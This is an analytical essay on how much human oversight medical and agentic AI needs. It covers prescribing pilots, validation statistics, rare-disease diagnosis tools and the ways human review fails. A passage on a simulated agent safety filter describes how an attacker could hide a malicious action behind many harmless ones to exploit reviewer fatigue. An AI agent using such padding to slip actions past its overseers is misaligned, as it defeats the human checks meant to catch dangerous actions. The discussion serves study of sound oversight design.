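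Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions for moving to the next phase. Physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not receive the drug and needs a physician immediately. The state must also approve each step. The firm says two physicians review every prescription in the first phase, while HealthDay mentions only one.

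A numerical gate makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result, but 100 patients are too few to apply this one precisely. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%. The table shows how often an AI would get at least 95 agreements in 100.

| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 62% |
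| 93% | 29% |
| 90% | 6% |

The gate usually blocks an AI that physicians would disagree with 10% of the time. But it passes nearly a third of AIs that fall two percentage points short of the standard, and it blocks more than a third of those that meet the standard exactly. The state could require the whole confidence interval to lie above a chosen minimum. To pass, an AI would then need either a test on more patients or a better result.

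The rule about hard stops is less strict than it sounds. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the AI recognises all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients. For rare safety-critical mistakes, the clinic or company should add constructed test cases, such as 300 invented patients who each have a reason not to receive the drug. If the AI triggers a hard stop for all 300, the upper bound on its miss rate falls to 1%, at least for patients like the invented ones.

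The low stakes make a short first phase easier to defend. Nolla's chief executive points out that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream. Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. These steps address the two main complaints about Doctronic, which were that the board had no say and that the company's own staff assessed its results.

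### Doctors in training and users of AI agents

Hospitals already reduce supervision in stages for doctors in training. At first a senior doctor is in the room, then on call nearby, and later only reviews the finished work. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed deciding how much supervision a trainee needs separately for each activity, such as managing an asthma attack, so a trainee can work alone on one activity while still being closely supervised on another. For each activity, the trainee moves from observing, to acting under direct supervision, to acting with help available on request, to acting alone, and finally to supervising others.

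The state's slides for the Utah board mention a "digital residency" as one possible route to licensing medical AI. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that AI prescribers should meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors. The comparison with medical training is useful because it emphasizes separate activities and because supervisors also consider whether a trainee knows when to ask for help, which an AI's record should include too. Doctronic's figures show how often the AI asked for help unnecessarily, and the 9% of renewals that physicians wanted to hold give some idea of how often it failed to ask.

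Supervisors can infer more from a medical trainee's success than from an AI's. A trainee who manages asthma well has probably understood things that apply to other lung diseases, whereas an AI that does so may have learned something much narrower. A trainee's abilities also change slowly, while a company can replace a model overnight. If a trainee misunderstands a drug, the mistake affects that trainee's patients, but the same misunderstanding in an AI can affect everyone who uses it on the same day. However, testers can run an AI on thousands of stored cases in an afternoon, far more than a trainee could work through.

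People who use AI agents for their own work reduce supervision without formal stages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

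That may be a sensible way to supervise programming, where the user can see the result quickly and undo a change. It would suit prescriptions less well, because the patient may have taken the drug before anyone notices the mistake. A measured error rate would also be a better reason to reduce supervision than users' growing trust, because the data don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments, or whether the users who kept using the agent were just the ones it worked well for.

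### What should bring full review back

Doctronic's agreement has three phases but names no event that automatically returns the pilot to an earlier one, though the state can end the pilot at any time for any reason. A clinic that relies on someone deciding to restore supervision will probably restore it late, because by then staff have other work and the AI has a good reputation. The invented referral clinic could write down its conditions for restoring supervision before it reduces any.

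| Event | Immediate response | Condition for reducing review again |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the model or its settings | Specialists approve every case | The new version passes the sequential test |
| A new type of patient appears, or the clinic changes a test | Specialists approve every case of that type | That type has its own sufficient record |
| The AI makes a serious error | The AI stops deciding similar cases, and specialists re-examine past ones | The clinic has found the cause and tested the correction |
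| The monthly sample contains three or more errors | Specialists approve every case | The error rate is again below the limit |

Small adjustments count as changes to the model. Doctronic saw that some escalations were overly cautious, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. The 91% agreement describes the system before such tuning. The tuned system would approve requests it used to find doubtful, and physicians are likely to agree with those approvals less often. In a commentary that TechTarget summarises, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

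Restarting the whole process after every minor update could keep the clinic in first-stage review permanently, or discourage the developer from fixing known faults. Replaying stored cases can shorten the process. In the eighth month, the clinic can run the new version on the records of its 1,400 reviewed patients. If 20 recommendations change, specialists can examine those 20 first. If most of the changes are improvements, a shorter period of full review may be enough. Replay doesn't work for an AI that interviews patients, because a new version may ask different questions and nobody knows how the earlier patients would have answered them.

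Each new type of case needs its own stage of supervision. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety and hopes to add some later, including drugs for diabetes. Its record with tablets would be weak evidence that it asks the right questions about injections. In the referral clinic, the first child would start at the first stage while adults remained at a later one.

One serious error in 250 cases raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1.2% to about 1.9%, which may still be within the clinic's limit. But if the AI sent home a dying patient because it ignored a finding in the notes, it has probably ignored the same finding in others. The clinic should search its records for those patients before recalculating the error rate.

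The monthly sample has to be large enough to reveal a rise in errors. With 50 random reviews a month and an error rate of 1%, specialists would find three or more errors in only 1.4% of months, or about once in six years. If the rate jumps to 10%, reviewers who catch every error would find at least three in 89% of months. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would do so in only 58% of months, so a serious decline could easily go undetected until the second month. A fixed percentage makes detection harder in a small service, because 5% of 100 renewals is only five reviews, which would usually contain no errors even if the AI were wrong 10% of the time. The clinic should set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage, and keep to that minimum even after a long run of good results.

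## What happened in medicine when cases were few or the disease was new

A monthly sample would eventually show the hypothetical clinic that its AI had got worse. Many American hospitals were already using an AI every day when COVID-19 arrived in the spring of 2020, and their staff had a cruder signal, a jump in the number of alerts.

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The Epic Sepsis Model uses hospital records to estimate which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient's score passes a threshold, the software alerts the staff, who examine the patient and decide on treatment. The model therefore influences who gets attention first.

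In 2021, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported that the University of Michigan Hospital's committee for clinical AI had decided in April 2020 to stop using the model. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising too many false alarms.

Andrew Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts in 24 US hospitals and found that they rose 43% within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case. The hospitals also had about a third fewer patients, so alerts per patient roughly doubled. Xu, Ko and Kvedar cite this rise in alerts in *AI agents in clinical practice* (2026) as an example of a model losing accuracy as conditions change. But the count doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some probably did need urgent attention.

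Michigan confirmed its first COVID-19 cases on 10 March 2020, so the hospital switched the model off between three and seven weeks later. Staff could notice the problem without a track record for the new disease because alerts interrupt their work. If COVID-19 had lowered the scores instead, there would have been fewer alerts and probably fewer complaints. Only random checks like the invented clinic's would then have found the missed patients.

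Switching the model off also removed the alerts for patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis, so staff had to find those patients on their own. A hospital could in principle keep the alerts for patients who don't have the new disease, but in April 2020 COVID-19 tests were scarce, and it was hard to tell quickly which patients had it.

### Prediction models built during the outbreak

Researchers also built hundreds of new models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict how ill a patient would become. By early 2021, a *BMJ* review by Laure Wynants and colleagues had covered 232 of them and found only two promising enough to test further. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed models that used chest X-rays and CT scans. None of the 62 studies they examined in detail had produced a model fit for clinical use.

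Many of the faults were in the data. Because scans of COVID-19 patients were scarce, researchers combined images from different sources, and some used scans of young children as examples of people without the disease. A model could then score well by telling adults from children. Testing it on more images from the same sources would not reveal the mistake.

A doctor approving each result might not have noticed it either. When such a model labels an adult with COVID-19 as positive, the label is correct, so the doctor has no reason to object. A radiologist who looked through twenty training images from each group would probably have noticed that one group consisted of children. When data are scarce, some expert time is better spent inspecting the training cases than approving outputs. For many of the COVID-19 models, outside reviewers inspected the training cases only after publication.

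### Searching hospital records for rare diseases

A rare disease poses a different problem, because the local clinic may have no experience of it while specialists elsewhere have treated and described it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* notes that most clinicians may see only a few such cases in their careers. It also mentions a news story about a family who used ChatGPT, with data from their doctors, to identify a neurological disease that doctors had long misdiagnosed. The story shows that this can happen but not how often, because families misled by a chatbot are less likely to make the news.

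Software can search medical records for patients who may have a rare disease that nobody has suspected. Groza and colleagues describe a tool for AADC deficiency, an inherited disorder that affects movement and development. It searched doctors' notes for combinations of signs such as low muscle tone and delayed development, then ranked patients by how closely they resembled a typical case. In a test on old records, it could have flagged confirmed or likely cases years earlier. Groza and colleagues caution that studies like this one use past records and cover one disease at a time, so they don't show what would happen if doctors acted on the flags.

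The number of false alarms matters as much as the number of patients found. Suppose a tool scans 300,000 records for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It finds 27 of the 30 patients who have the disease but also flags 1% of everyone else, which is about 3,000 people. Specialists who can review 200 people a month would need about 15 months to review everyone flagged.

Experts in rare kidney diseases face a similar burden when software ranks the variants in a patient's DNA that might explain the illness. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Rare Diseases*, nevertheless recommend reaching a sensitivity of about 90% before trying to reduce false positives, because missing a harmful variant is far worse than reviewing a harmless one. They describe their targets as aspirational and note that the benefits have been most consistent in specialised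 centres with carefully prepared data.

Putting sensitivity first makes sense when experts can review every flagged case, but it can backfire when they can't. If the specialists in the screening example see flagged patients in no particular order, they will find about two real cases in the first month. A stricter setting might flag only 18 of the 30 real cases but just 150 other patients by mistake. The specialists could then see everyone flagged and find all 18 cases in the same month.

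### How DeepRare reaches a diagnosis

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which suggests diagnoses to doctors who already suspect a rare disease. A language model controls the system, which first translates the doctor's description into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of abnormal findings, and discards any phrase that doesn't closely match a term. It uses these terms to search medical literature, rare-disease databases and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases, and also runs two older diagnostic programs.

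The language model then proposes a list of diseases, searches for more information about each one and decides whether it still fits the patient. If it rules them all out, the process starts again with a wider search. Otherwise the doctor receives a ranked list with an explanation for each disease and links to the evidence. Software checks the links and removes any that don't work.

This design does not require training a model on each disease, which is useful when there are only a handful of patients. But it still depends on somebody having described the disease. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers discover about 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year, and a search will find little about one that doctors first saw last month. The search for similar cases also leaves out any sign that is missing from the standard vocabulary, although the language model receives the original description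 before it makes its final diagnosis.

### Accuracy by data set

DeepRare's accuracy varied widely with the source of the cases. The table shows its results from patients' signs and symptoms alone, without genetic data.

| Data set | Source | Cases | Correct disease ranked first | Correct disease in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Research papers | 40 | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| LIRICAL | Research papers | 370 | 56.0% | 67.6% |
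| DDD | Research papers | 2,283 | 43.0% | 56.7% |
| RAMEDIS | Reports from scientists | 624 | 72.6% | 84.6% |
| MyGene2 | Reports from patients | 146 | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| HMS | German clinic | 88 | 57.0% | 70.9% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | Boston hospital | 1,875 | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| Xinhua | Shanghai hospital | 975 | 58.3% | 74.4% |

The headline figure of 57.18% is the plain average of the first seven rows, so the 40 MME cases count as much as the 2,283 in DDD. Counting every patient equally gives about 44%. The Boston result is probably a better guide for a general hospital than the headline figure, since those cases come from ordinary discharge summaries. However, a language model selected the Boston cases from their diagnostic codes, and GPT-4o judged whether DeepRare's answers were correct, so the figures depend on how reliable those two steps were.

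DeepRare's accuracy also varied by part of the body. It ranked the right disease first in 66% of kidney and urinary cases but only 31% of lung cases. A hospital using it could reasonably give lung specialists more time to review its suggestions, if they diagnose lung cases more accurately than DeepRare does.

Adding genetic data helped more than switching programs. For 168 patients at the Shanghai hospital, DeepRare's share of correct first diagnoses rose from 39.9% with symptoms alone to 69.1% with genetic data as well. Exomiser, an older program that also combines symptoms with genetic data and runs inside DeepRare, reached 55.9% on the same patients. At a second hospital, in Hunan, DeepRare reached 63.6% and Exomiser 58.0%, a difference of about nine of the 162 patients. For a patient who hasn't had a genetic test, paying for one may be a better use of money than paying for another opinion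 on the same symptoms.

Researchers disagree about how much language models add by themselves. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that language models remain less accurate than traditional tools for rare diseases. Some of these researchers helped create Exomiser, one of the traditional tools, but Zhao and colleagues' own results partly support their conclusion. PhenoBrain, an older program, put the right disease in its top five in 53.1% of cases on average, more than any language model without DeepRare's tools. DeepRare combines language models with traditional tools, so its success doesn't show that a hospital could replace the older tools with a chatbot.

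### What the physicians checked

Ten rare-disease specialists reviewed 180 of DeepRare's cases, with three physicians assigned to each. They judged whether each reference was reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis, and on average they accepted 95.4% of the references. The summary of *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026) describes this result as agreement on the system's "reasoning chains". *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which presents another rare-disease system, more precisely calls it reference accuracy.

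A real, relevant reference can support a wrong diagnosis. DeepRare's first diagnosis was correct in at most about 73% of cases in any data set, so it was probably wrong in at least a quarter of the 180 sampled cases. If the physicians had rejected every reference in those cases, the average could hardly have exceeded 75%. They must have accepted many references that supported a wrong diagnosis.

The 95.4% figure suggests that a doctor who follows DeepRare's links will usually reach a real and relevant source, which is an advantage over a chatbot that invents citations. But it doesn't show that the diagnosis is right or that the system has mentioned the evidence against it.

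Zhao and colleagues also had specialists examine 200 cases in which DeepRare's top five did not include the right disease. Their findings show that checking the references would help little. The last column lists a check that might catch each kind of failure.

| Why DeepRare failed | Share of failures | A check that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| It gave findings the wrong weight | 41.0% | A specialist weighs the findings before seeing DeepRare's answer |
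| It chose a disease with similar signs | 38.5% | A genetic or laboratory test that separates the two diseases |
| It chose a medically related disease | 15.5% | A specialist compares the related diseases |
| It made a factual error in its reasoning | 2.5% | A doctor checks the explanation against a reliable source |
| It misused the evidence it had found | 2.5% | A doctor opens the cited sources |

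In one example of the most common failure, DeepRare gave too much weight to an antibody that occurs in many conditions and too little to a very low enzyme level that pointed strongly to one disease. An explanation with this kind of error can still have every fact right, so a reviewer who checks only facts and citations could miss it. Problems with facts and citations caused about 5% of these failures.

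### Doctors, AI and both on the same cases

Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with five physicians on 163 cases from the Shanghai hospital. Each physician had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases. The physicians received the same standardised list of findings as DeepRare and could use search engines but not AI. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of cases, while the physicians did so in 54.6% on average. DeepRare included the right disease in its top five in 78.5% of cases, and the physicians did so in 65.6%.

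The conditions favoured the AI in some ways. The physicians couldn't examine the patients or ask further questions. They could list fewer than five diseases if they felt confident, which would lower their top-five score when they were wrong. The researchers started with 200 cases but removed those the physicians thought contained too little information. A hospital can't remove such patients, and has to decide who should see them and what to ask next.

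Zhao and colleagues describe DeepRare as the first computer model to do better than expert physicians at diagnosing rare diseases. Yet they cite a 2025 paper by Xiaohao Mao and colleagues whose title makes a similar claim for PhenoBrain. That study compared PhenoBrain with 50 specialists on 75 cases. PhenoBrain included the right disease in its top three predictions in 61.3% of cases, more often than the specialists did. Combining its predictions with theirs raised the figure to 76.8%.

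DeepRare's comparison did not include physicians using the system. Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google tested physicians working with a different diagnostic model in a 2025 study. Twenty internists read 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with two assigned to each case. Each internist first listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised the list using either ordinary search tools alone or search tools and the AI.

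| Who made the list | Correct disease in top ten |
|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search tools | 44.4% |
| Doctors with search tools and the AI | 51.7% |
| The AI alone | 59.1% |

The AI helped the doctors, but they still did worse than the AI alone, which matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI outperformed people working alone. In the PhenoBrain study, specialists and the program together did better than the program alone, perhaps because the specialists had knowledge of their fields that the program lacked. A hospital should therefore not assume that adding a doctor will improve an AI's answer on a rare disease, or that specialists can't improve it because general doctors didn't.

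Both studies used written cases that someone had eventually diagnosed. The journal's cases are also chosen for their difficulty, so the doctors knew to look beyond common explanations. In an ordinary clinic, a large part of the task is recognising that a patient with a cough might have something unusual.

### A proposal for rare breast cancers

When a hospital has only a dozen cases of a disease, even a good test result leaves a lot of doubt. *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (Alshreef, 2026) proposes rules for using AI when cases are this scarce. It covers cancers such as metaplastic breast cancer, an aggressive form with varied tissue and few clinical trials. The paper presents no data on whether the rules work.

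The first rule is to state exactly what the AI is for, including the type of cancer, the users and the decision it supports, and to list the uses nobody has tested. In Alshreef's hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI to suggest which patients with metaplastic cancer might benefit from more imaging, molecular tests or referral to a specialist service. A group of specialists considers each suggestion, and the AI may not diagnose anyone or choose a treatment.

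The next step is to validate the AI with methods suited to small numbers. If an AI is right in 11 of 12 cases, its measured accuracy is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. Alshreef wants researchers to report such intervals and to label early results as exploratory. If no outside hospital has enough cases for an independent test, researchers can test the AI on later patients from the same hospital. They can also train it on data from all but one of several hospitals, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test site.

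Combining several rare cancers gives researchers more cases, but good overall accuracy can hide poor results on one of them. Alshreef therefore asks for separate results for each type where there are enough cases. Artificial cases may help with training, but a test of clinical performance should use only real patients.

Specialists would review the outputs in their own fields, with pathologists checking tissue results and radiologists checking images. The hospital would define in advance when they should override the AI, for example when its answer conflicts with other tests, its confidence is low, or the patient falls outside the group it was tested on. The hospital would also record every disagreement between the specialists and the AI.

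These precautions are sensible, but they leave the hardest staffing choices open. The framework sets no minimum number of cases before review can be reduced and includes no plan for when specialists are too busy. It also relies partly on the AI's confidence, which a dozen cases are too few to calibrate. The rule about patients outside the tested group is easier to apply because it is a fixed trigger.

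### From accuracy to a decision about reviews

A hospital deciding where to use its specialists needs to know how many of the AI's errors they would correct, how many right answers they would spoil, how long this would take and how much harm it would prevent. It can't work out even the first of these from separate accuracy figures. In the comparison of 163 cases, DeepRare's first diagnosis was right in about 105 cases and wrong in 58, while an average physician was right in about 89. Those averages are consistent with the physician being right in anywhere from none to all of the 58 cases that DeepRare got wrong.

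Accuracy figures also leave out how much harm each error would do. Of the 200 DeepRare failures that specialists examined, 31 involved a related disease, an error that may do little harm if both diseases have the same treatment.

Evidence on doctors' time is also lacking. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepRare's references significantly reduce the time doctors need for a decision and that expert assessment validated this. But the assessment they describe asked physicians to judge the references, which doesn't measure time saved. The AMIE study recorded how long overseeing physicians took, but it used patient actors and established diseases.

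Evidence from prospective use is scarce. Xu, Ko and Kvedar list 29 AI agents for medicine and medical research and grade the evidence for each on a four-step scale. They put 20 on the lowest step and nine, including DeepRare, on the second. None reached the third, which requires a prospective study of the effect on clinical work, or the fourth, which requires a randomised trial, or something close to one, that measures patient outcomes. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) likewise says that DeepRare's clinical impact "remains to be proven".

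A trial for a single rare disease would be difficult. Groza and colleagues report that around 30% to 50% of trials of treatments for rare diseases enrol fewer than 50 people. Researchers could instead include many diseases in one trial of how to divide the work. They could, for example, randomly assign clinics to have specialists review either every case or only those that meet fixed triggers, then compare missed diagnoses, harm and specialist hours. They would still need to examine the results for each disease separately.

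Before such a trial, a hospital can run the AI in silent mode, as Groza and colleagues recommend. The AI gives an answer for each patient, but the doctors don't see it and care continues as usual. Suppose the invented clinic does this for 200 patients and later tests show that the AI was wrong about 40. If the specialists were right about 12 of those 40, reviews could correct at most 30% of the AI's errors, unless seeing the AI's answer also helped the specialists. With an error rate of 20% and a loss of 50 units per error, each review would save at most 3 units on average, minus the loss from any right answers that the specialists changed to wrong ones. If the specialists were right about none of the 40, the clinic would do better to spend the money on a more informative test.

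## How human review fails and how to test it

A silent trial tests specialists before the work becomes routine. Once real reviews begin, they see recommendations that are usually right, face a queue, and get less practice because the AI does more of the work. A clinic that measured a catch rate of 60% in the first month can't assume that the rate is still 60% in the sixth.

### Accepting a wrong answer

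Automation bias has several plausible causes. *Trust or Verify*, the plan for a trial with physicians, lists long shifts, too much faith in technology, the habit of leaving mental effort to a machine, and the feeling that someone else is responsible.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

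Physicians given advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% on average for their diagnoses and reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the faulty advice and 90.5% with the error-free advice. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those three was about 28 points.

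Since no group worked without AI, the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. Some of the physicians who received faulty recommendations might have done as badly alone. The remedy depends on why a physician erred, because those who abandon a right answer need protection from the AI's influence, while those who never had one need more information about the patient.

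The referral clinic can tell these apart because its specialists record an answer before they see the AI's. Suppose the AI is wrong about 40 patients. If the specialists' first answers were right for 24 of those patients but their final answers were right for only 16, they changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. If both figures are 16, automation bias is probably not the main problem.

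Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could make matters worse, because people can also give an AI too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people responded too weakly to AI predictions overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. However, they made less effort when the AI was confident. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a related study of several hundred radiologists. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, yet their average performance stayed about the same when they could use it.

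A warning about a particular case may work better than general scepticism. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. On a new disease, however, all three models might approve the same wrong answer. The clinic could therefore show reviewers only the red lights, because green ones might discourage them from checking.

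### How each request weakens the next review

The clinic's specialists together review about ten cases each working day, but someone who supervises a coding agent may have to approve hundreds of commands and file changes. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) examined how many of these actions a safety filter should send to a person. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the filter sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer.

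This reviewer is perfect for the first C requests and then tires. On request number ℓ, the chance of stopping a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), limited to between 0.2 and 1

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Even a harmless request therefore lowers the chance of stopping a dangerous action by 2 percentage points in each later review past the 25th, until that chance reaches its 20% minimum.

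Suppose the 35th request has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Reviewing it stops 0.08 dangerous actions on average (0.1 × 0.8). If ten dangerous actions follow before the reviewer reaches the minimum, the extra review reduces the number of them stopped by 0.2 on average (10 × 0.02). In this model, letting the 35th action through unseen is therefore safer, so safety can peak below full escalation, as it did in Turan's simulation.

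| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the filter escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind harmless ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the filter escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a filter that escalated only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

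None of these results measures human fatigue. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and acknowledges that the peak follows from it. The danger labels were Turan's own judgements. A separate test of whether reviewers agree about risk used three language-model personas instead of people, and they agreed only moderately. The risk scores came from working software, but the filter performed poorly on these deliberately difficult actions, so it let many dangerous ones through. The study shows how too much escalation could reduce safety, but it doesn't establish how many requests a person can review before this happens.

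*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. There is some evidence for this, but much of it comes from users' own reports, so an organisation has to measure how long its own reviewers stay attentive. It can compare the share of known errors they catch early and late in a session. If they catch 80% in the first hour and 50% in the third, the third hour is a poor time to review dangerous cases.

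Breaks, rotation between tasks, and software checks for anything that doesn't need judgement can help. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend grouping related actions, so that a person reviews a finished piece of work instead of approving each step. Grouping works only if the steps are reversible.

### When there is almost nothing to find

A well-rested reviewer can also become inattentive after learning that the AI is nearly always right. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, published by Wharton, summarises an economic argument by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Careful checking takes effort that employers usually can't observe. As the AI improves, checking is less likely to find an error, so employers have to pay reviewers more to make the effort worthwhile.

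Suppose a careful check catches every error but takes effort the reviewer values at €2, and the employer pays a bonus whenever the final answer is right. A reviewer who skips the check loses the bonus only if the AI is wrong, so checking is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least €2 divided by the AI's error rate.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed for each right answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | €20 |
| 1% | €200 |
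| 0.1% | €2,000 |

The employer would also have to pay this bonus on every case, since the final answers would all be right. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more elaborate schemes, such as random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, can't avoid the problem if they depend only on how often the final answers are right. The necessary payment may grow more slowly than in the table, but it still grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

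Doctors also check results because they care about patients, and some may need no bonus. But that motive can weaken in the same way, because a tenth check that finds nothing feels less useful than the first. Bastani and Cachon's argument is more convincing as a warning about the direction of change than as a way to set salaries. It applies less to the first weeks of an unprecedented task, when the AI may still make frequent mistakes, than to later months, when the AI has improved.

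Employers facing this problem might delay using the AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon suggest that an AI with predictable weaknesses would be easier to supervise, because people could concentrate on those weaknesses. Nobody knows them at the start of a new task, which is another reason to record errors by type.

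Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is €40, a reviewer who skips a check loses €2 on average (0.05 × €40), however good the AI is. The employer pays about €2 per case, compared with €200 under the first scheme when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The tests used real survey and protein data, but the reviewers were simulated and responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes.

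*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental effort and reduced the number of tasks people completed. Some people relied less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were. A clinic that pays its specialists for vigilance should therefore expect them to review fewer patients, and should check whether they reject more of the AI's correct answers.

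A falling override rate can mean that reviewers have become less vigilant or that the AI has improved and left them less to correct. If overrides have fallen from 20 a month to two while confirmatory tests on randomly chosen patients still find as many errors as before, the reviewers are probably checking less carefully.

### Skills that fade or never form

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that more motivation can't solve. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose their skills and their grasp of the situation, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

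A colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) suggests that this can happen to experienced doctors. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study examined whether regular use of AI affected how well doctors performed the procedure without it. It covered 1,443 procedures done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*.

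The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The association remained when the analysis also accounted for patients' age and sex.

This result is worrying, but the study observed ordinary practice without randomly assigning doctors to use AI. Other changes, such as a heavier workload or different patients, could have contributed. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost the ability to recognise adenomas or had become used to letting the AI direct their attention. The distinction matters because a habit of looking less actively might disappear after a few days without AI, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

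Specialists facing a new disease have no established skill to lose, but if they see the disease only through the AI's summaries, they may never learn which signs matter. Mitchell and colleagues consider this loss of critical thinking especially worrying when people are learning new tasks.

They argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", and describe how the damage could spread to the AI. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve anything that sounds confident, training will favour confident explanations, which make later errors harder to notice. An organisation can reduce this risk by including approvals in the training data only if a second reader has confirmed them.

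Mitchell and colleagues' position paper brings together evidence from several fields but does not test whether its proposed remedies work. To the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, they reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan and authorising its actions. That difference is real and will make adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

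Regular practice without AI is an obvious remedy, though it is unclear how much people need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which the share of cases that people must work on themselves to maintain their skill is

h = γ / (φ × π + γ)

Here π is the AI's error rate, φ is how fast people learn, and γ is how fast they forget. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they must work on 50% of cases when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and on 91% when it is wrong 1% of the time. The paper estimates that radiologists must work on more than 90% of cases.

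Those figures are so high because the model assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper also considers the case where people learn from checking correct answers. If checking a correct answer teaches them half as much as diagnosing a failure, the shares in this example fall to about 15% and 17%, so a more reliable AI requires only slightly more practice. A department should find out how much its staff learn from ordinary cases before it gives up most of the benefit of its AI.

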